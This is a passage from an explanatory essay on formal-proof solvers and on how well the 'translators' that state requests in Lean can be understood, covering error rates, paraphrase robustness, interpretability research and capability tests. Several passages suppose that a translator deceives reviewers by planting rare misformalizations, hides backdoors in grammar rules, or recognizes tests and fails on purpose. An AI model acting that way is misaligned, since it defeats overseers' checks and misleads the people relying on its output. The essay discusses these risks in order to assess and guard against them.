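A companion entry, *Relevant limited AI*, adds that nobody has described a plan that could save the world using only the ability to tell which theorems are provable. It also says humanity probably could not agree to build only oracles of this kind.

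A solver limited to one bit per answer can still deliver a whole design. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post, explains how to do this with yes-or-no questions. People first ask whether some valid design has a code that begins with 0. The answer fixes the first digit, and they continue with the second. An ordinary program can generate all these questions from one specification, so the translator still has only one statement to write. But the post identifies the same main obstacle as Bob, which is that the questions people most want to answer have no mathematical definition.

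Another forum post, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, responds to the claim that such an oracle would be useless by proposing 20 uses. They include secure encryption, the best possible computer chip for a given task, and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". However, the post assumes that the oracle can formalize loosely worded problems by itself. Commenters objected that this was often the hard part, and one expected some of the uses to require a strongly superhuman general intelligence. The post's author then estimated that only two or three of the 20 would be practical before AI progress becomes explosive, which puts s at 10% to 15% in the model.

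A better reply to Yudkowsky is that some valuable requests, such as proving open conjectures in Lean or verifying software, already have formal statements or could easily get them. Miranda notes that Amazon's cloud division already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its access-rule language. An older example of verified software is seL4. A much stronger solver could make such proofs practical for far more of the software that people depend on. Tegmark and Omohundro want data-centre chips that refuse to run an AI program unless it is certified safe. It's fairly easy to state formally that a chip must reject any program without a valid certificate, but much harder to state what a program must satisfy to be certified.

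*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* accepts that software and hardware built to specification would be extremely useful, but doubts that they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe from other AI systems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which requests are valuable. Yudkowsky's standard places almost all the value in questions that nobody can yet state. But a mathematician or a software company would still find a solver remarkably useful if it delivered only what people can state today, and a weak translator could pass it many of those requests.

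A cheap solver also makes it less important to know the right theorem in advance. A researcher with a half-formed idea could have the translator state 20 versions of it and see which ones the solver can prove or disprove. At the OEIS Open limit of $50 per attempt, this would cost at most $1,000. It would speed up the work Bob describes of thinking up theorems, at least in fields where the translator can state the versions correctly. The researcher would still have to decide which of the true versions matter.

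## What would it take to call a translator well understood?

A weak translator costs the system some of its answers, and in return developers hope to understand it well. "Well understood" can mean four things:

- developers have measured how often it makes mistakes on the requests it will actually receive;
- its formal statements keep the same meaning when someone rewords a request harmlessly;
- people can read its inner workings and follow how it reaches an output;
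- tests show that it lacks certain abilities, such as hiding a flaw from a reviewer.

None of these guarantees the others. A large general model might misstate only 1% of requests even though nobody knows how it works or whether it could deceive a reviewer. A translator that drops the `ℚ` from the Erdős–Straus conjecture under every wording of the request is stable but wrong. A small network may be too weak to deceive anyone and still get most statements wrong, for reasons nobody can find in its parameters.

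### Measuring the error rate

To measure a translator's error rate, developers need a random sample of real requests and experts who can judge whether each formal statement is faithful. If a request is ambiguous, developers must also ask the person who made it what they meant. A benchmark is a poor substitute. Kimina-Autoformalizer, for example, did well on competition problems but badly on university textbooks.

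A translator's average error rate can be low even if it often fails on the requests that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of requests are routine and have a 1% error rate, while 5% come from the frontier of a field and have a 40% error rate. The overall rate is just under 3%. If users send harder requests to a stronger solver, so that half come from the frontier, the overall rate rises to 20.5% even though the translator hasn't changed.

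Developers need a separate measurement for each kind of request. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of statements are wrong, they must check about 300 and find no mistakes. That is practical for school algebra, but it would be a large project for frontier research because few people are qualified to grade the statements.

This approach works for a model of any size, because nobody has to look inside the model. But it gives weak evidence about deliberate flaws. A translator that plants a flaw in one statement in a thousand would pass a check of 300 statements about 74% of the time. It would pass more often if it could recognize a test and avoid planting flaws during it.

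### Rewording a request

A stable translator has to produce the same meaning every time, but the text can vary. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that the same system may give different outputs on different runs.

Language models often fail this test. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that rewording a statement affected both whether the two models' output compiled and whether it was faithful. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded undergraduate and competition problems using fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and left the formulas unchanged. They report that the outputs before and after rewording were equivalent in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Even these figures look too high,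 because a pair could count as equivalent only if both outputs compiled, and the paper's table shows that this happened in 7% to 21% of cases for the four general models.

Their finding about the type of failure is more useful. Most mismatches arose because at least one version did not compile, for example because the model wrote `SimpleGroup` where Mathlib has `IsSimpleGroup`. When both versions compiled, they were usually almost identical. This is fairly good news for a translator, because the compiler catches such failures before the solver sees them. But the few statements that compiled were probably the easier ones.

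A good translator must also change its output when the meaning *does* change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested both requirements on seven models. Each model had to translate theorems and their informal proofs into Lean. The 744 problems came from miniF2F and MATH-500, two collections of competition-style problems.

The harmless changes came from two language models, which rewrote every theorem and proof either freely or as numbered steps. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced fully correct translations for 1.2% of the originals and 12.7% of one set of rewrites. ProofBridge, a small model trained to translate proofs, beat Google's much larger Gemini-3.1-Pro by 4 points on the original wording but lost to it on all four sets of rewrites. Some of this variation is chance, since each model had one attempt per input. In a further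 test with eight attempts, style still had a small but consistent effect.

For the meaningful changes, the researchers altered a single number or symbol, or deleted the reason for a step. For example, a proof might say that 2x + 3 = 17 gives 2x = 14, so x = 7. The altered proof has 2x = 16 instead. A faithful translation keeps the 16 so that Lean can detect the mistake, but most models restored the 14. Among the outputs that a judge model could classify, Gemini-3.1-Pro and four models trained as provers kept only 6% of the changed numbers and symbols in proofs, on average. ProofBridge kept 42%, and ProofFlow, a system that formalizes a proof step by step, kept 26%.

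Changes to the theorem itself matter more here, because the translator must write statements. On miniF2F, ProofBridge reproduced 79% of the changed numbers in theorems, while Gemini-3.1-Pro reproduced only 23% and otherwise reverted to the original. Gui and colleagues think Gemini tends to recall the original problem or solve it again. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it also asked for a proof and a changed theorem is often false. A translator that writes only statements has less reason to correct them.

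Reverting is still a serious fault in a translator. Suppose a mathematician asks whether 5/n, rather than 4/n, is always a sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. A translator that has learned the Erdős–Straus conjecture too well may send the solver the more famous version, with 4/n. The mathematician would then get a valid answer about 4/n instead of 5/n.

Training can reduce this tendency without making the model larger. ProofBridge started as Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The extra training raised the share of changed numbers in proofs that the model followed from 5–7% to about 40%.

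A translator should sometimes correct a mistake, such as the missing conditions in Erdős Problem 728. But it should tell the person about the correction, so that they can reject it if they meant what they wrote.

Developers could test stability by rewording each request several times and having the solver compare the resulting statements. Disagreement would be a warning, but as with two separate translators, agreement would not rule out a shared mistake.

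### Reading the inner workings

Researchers who want to understand how a neural network works look for *circuits*, groups of connected parts that carry out a recognizable job. They have applied their methods to commercial models, but the explanations are far from complete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced part of it with a substitute built from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to concepts that people recognize. They then traced how the features influenced one another, using the method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

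When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary neurons can describe its circuits about as compactly as specially trained features, which may make the circuits simpler to trace.

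Other researchers train models that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's parameters to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They examined 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, an early layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double. A later layer locates the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average, circuits in the sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

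Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. We can understand how the model does this task, but the model is still unreliable at it, and a test with only short lists would have missed the fault.

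Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains difficult. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but think it is infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

Even small sparse models remain mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each of a sample of parameters matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. One parameter, for instance, matters at the words "import" and "from". The descriptions held up for 15% and 10% of the nonzero parameters in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The true shares may be higher, because the descriptions were limited to nearby text.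 However, even a description that holds up doesn't explain what the parameter computes.

A readable circuit can also misdescribe the model. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues delete as many parts of the model as they can while the rest still performs the task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post from 2026, applied this method to sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The full model usually matches the pronoun to the first name, even when both people are the same gender. Many of the extracted circuits predicted a pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. That rule works on the examples used to find the circuit, where the genders always differ, but fails when both people are the same gender. The method even found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's.

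*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers split a model's parameters into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any given input. The model must then behave the same even when an adversary removes whichever combination of the other pieces would do the most damage. This makes it harder for a misleading circuit to pass. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. The model has 67 million parameters, about 120 times fewer than MathForm-8B.

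At MathForm-8B's size, the best candidate is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its developers trained it with an extra layer of labelled concepts just before the output, so they can calculate how much each concept contributed to a word. They can also trace an output to parts of the input and to training data. They report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In a translator, the concept layer might show that the idea of "for every" led to a `∀`, but it wouldn't show how the earlier layers derived that meaning from the person's words.

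### A translator written as code

Developers could use a neural network to write a translator that people can read, instead of trying to read the network itself. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a forum post, argues for this approach in general. People can check a readable program, as they can a proof, without trusting whoever wrote it. For example, an opaque model could write a medical program, and people could verify that it never recommends homeopathy.

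For a translator, the opaque model could write grammar rules such as these:

```
every A is B   becomes   ∀ x, A x → B x
some A is B    becomes   ∃ x, A x ∧ B x
```

If it wrote `→` in the second rule, every sentence of that form would have the fault from the prime-number example. A reviewer only has to notice this once. The solver can help by checking a test case in which nothing is A. "Some A is B" should be false there, but the faulty version is provable as long as anything exists.

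The rules also have to link ordinary words to formal definitions. Checking one link for every definition in Mathlib, at five minutes each, would take one person about 11,000 hours, or five to six working years. A team could do that, although contributors would keep adding definitions.

One objection in the comments below the post is that hard tasks have many edge cases, which would break a program built from hand-written rules. The post's author replies that the main problem with such programs was the labour of writing them, which many AI programmers could now supply. Labour may not be enough for a translator, because someone still has to think of the edge cases. The author also concedes that the opaque model must not hide backdoors that reviewers can't detect. In a large grammar, a flaw might appear only when two harmless-looking rules interact.

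The author also argues that if no readable program can do a task, then fully interpreting a neural network that does it must be impossible. As a compromise, a commenter suggests a program that combines readable search with a small network that makes judgements. A translator could use readable rules to list the possible meanings of a sentence and a small network to rank them. The network could still choose badly, but only among statements that the rules allow, and the user could see the alternatives.

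A translator made only of rules rejects any rewording outside its grammar instead of guessing. As with any controlled language, its weakness is that it covers only a limited range of wordings.

### Showing that an ability is missing

Some safety proposals rely on weak models being trustworthy because they are weak. To support the claim that a model is too weak to do something, testers have to try hard to make it succeed. If the worry is that a translator could slip a misformalization past a reviewer, testers would tell it to try, show it examples, give it many attempts, and train it on the attempts that worked. If it still fails, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability.

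If a model fails a test without this effort, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Tools made GPT-5.2 a much better translator, and they could also make a model better at deception. A test of harmful abilities must therefore include every tool the translator will have, which in this design includes a superhuman solver. A translator too weak to write a program with a hidden flaw might be able to get one from the solver just by stating formally what the flaw should do and which tests the program should pass.

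A model can also seem to behave well only because it lacks the ability to do otherwise. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, a faithful model should leave a gap where a step has lost its justification. The smallest model, Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, did this most often, in 43% of the classifiable outputs on miniF2F. But about two thirds of its apparently faithful outputs left the whole proof empty, and without those the figure drops to 13%. A more capable model with the same training might well fill the gaps.

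Claims that a model lacks an ability get weaker as models improve. Stronger models are more likely to have abilities that simple prompts don't bring out, so a better prompt or a little training can overturn an earlier result. They may also recognize a test and fail on purpose. Even 300 failed attempts show only that the success rate is probably below 1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 successes in a million requests.

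Translators pose a further difficulty because they need a model of people to judge intent, and that model would also help them guess what a reviewer will overlook. Testers therefore have to look for narrower failures, such as an inability to plan a deception across several requests.

### Do the ranges overlap?

We can roughly rank translation tasks by the ability they need. Fixed rules or a library lookup can handle the easiest requests. Specialized models with 7 or 8 billion parameters do well on many competition problems, but university textbooks need a strong general model. Research theorems with new definitions are harder still, and experts often need to correct even a frontier model's drafts. At least in mathematics, frontier translation therefore starts near the limit of what today's best general models can do.

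The table compares that level with the largest models that meet each meaning of "well understood".

| Meaning | Largest models that meet it today | Overlap with frontier translation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | Frontier models, roughly, on textbook statements | Possible, but experts would have to grade a sample of frontier requests |
| Stable under rewording | None of the seven that Gui and colleagues tested | None shown |
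| Readable workings | Tens of millions of parameters, for selected behaviours | None |
| Lacks harmful abilities | Perhaps specialists with a few billion parameters, if tests confirm it | Little or none |

Researchers are very far from being able to read the workings of a capable translator. Even MathForm-8B, which is far from a frontier translator, is much larger than any model whose parameters they can explain in detail. Steerling-8B narrows the gap in size, but mainly the last step of its computation can be explained. Sets of readable grammar rules can grow much larger, but they work only where people have already settled the definitions and the wording.

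Stability may be easier to achieve, since ProofBridge improved through training alone and developers can test models of any size. Showing that a translator lacks certain abilities becomes harder as developers make it good enough for frontier requests. A measured error rate is therefore the meaning developers could most plausibly apply to a frontier translator soon, but it offers the least protection against a translator that deliberately misleads people.
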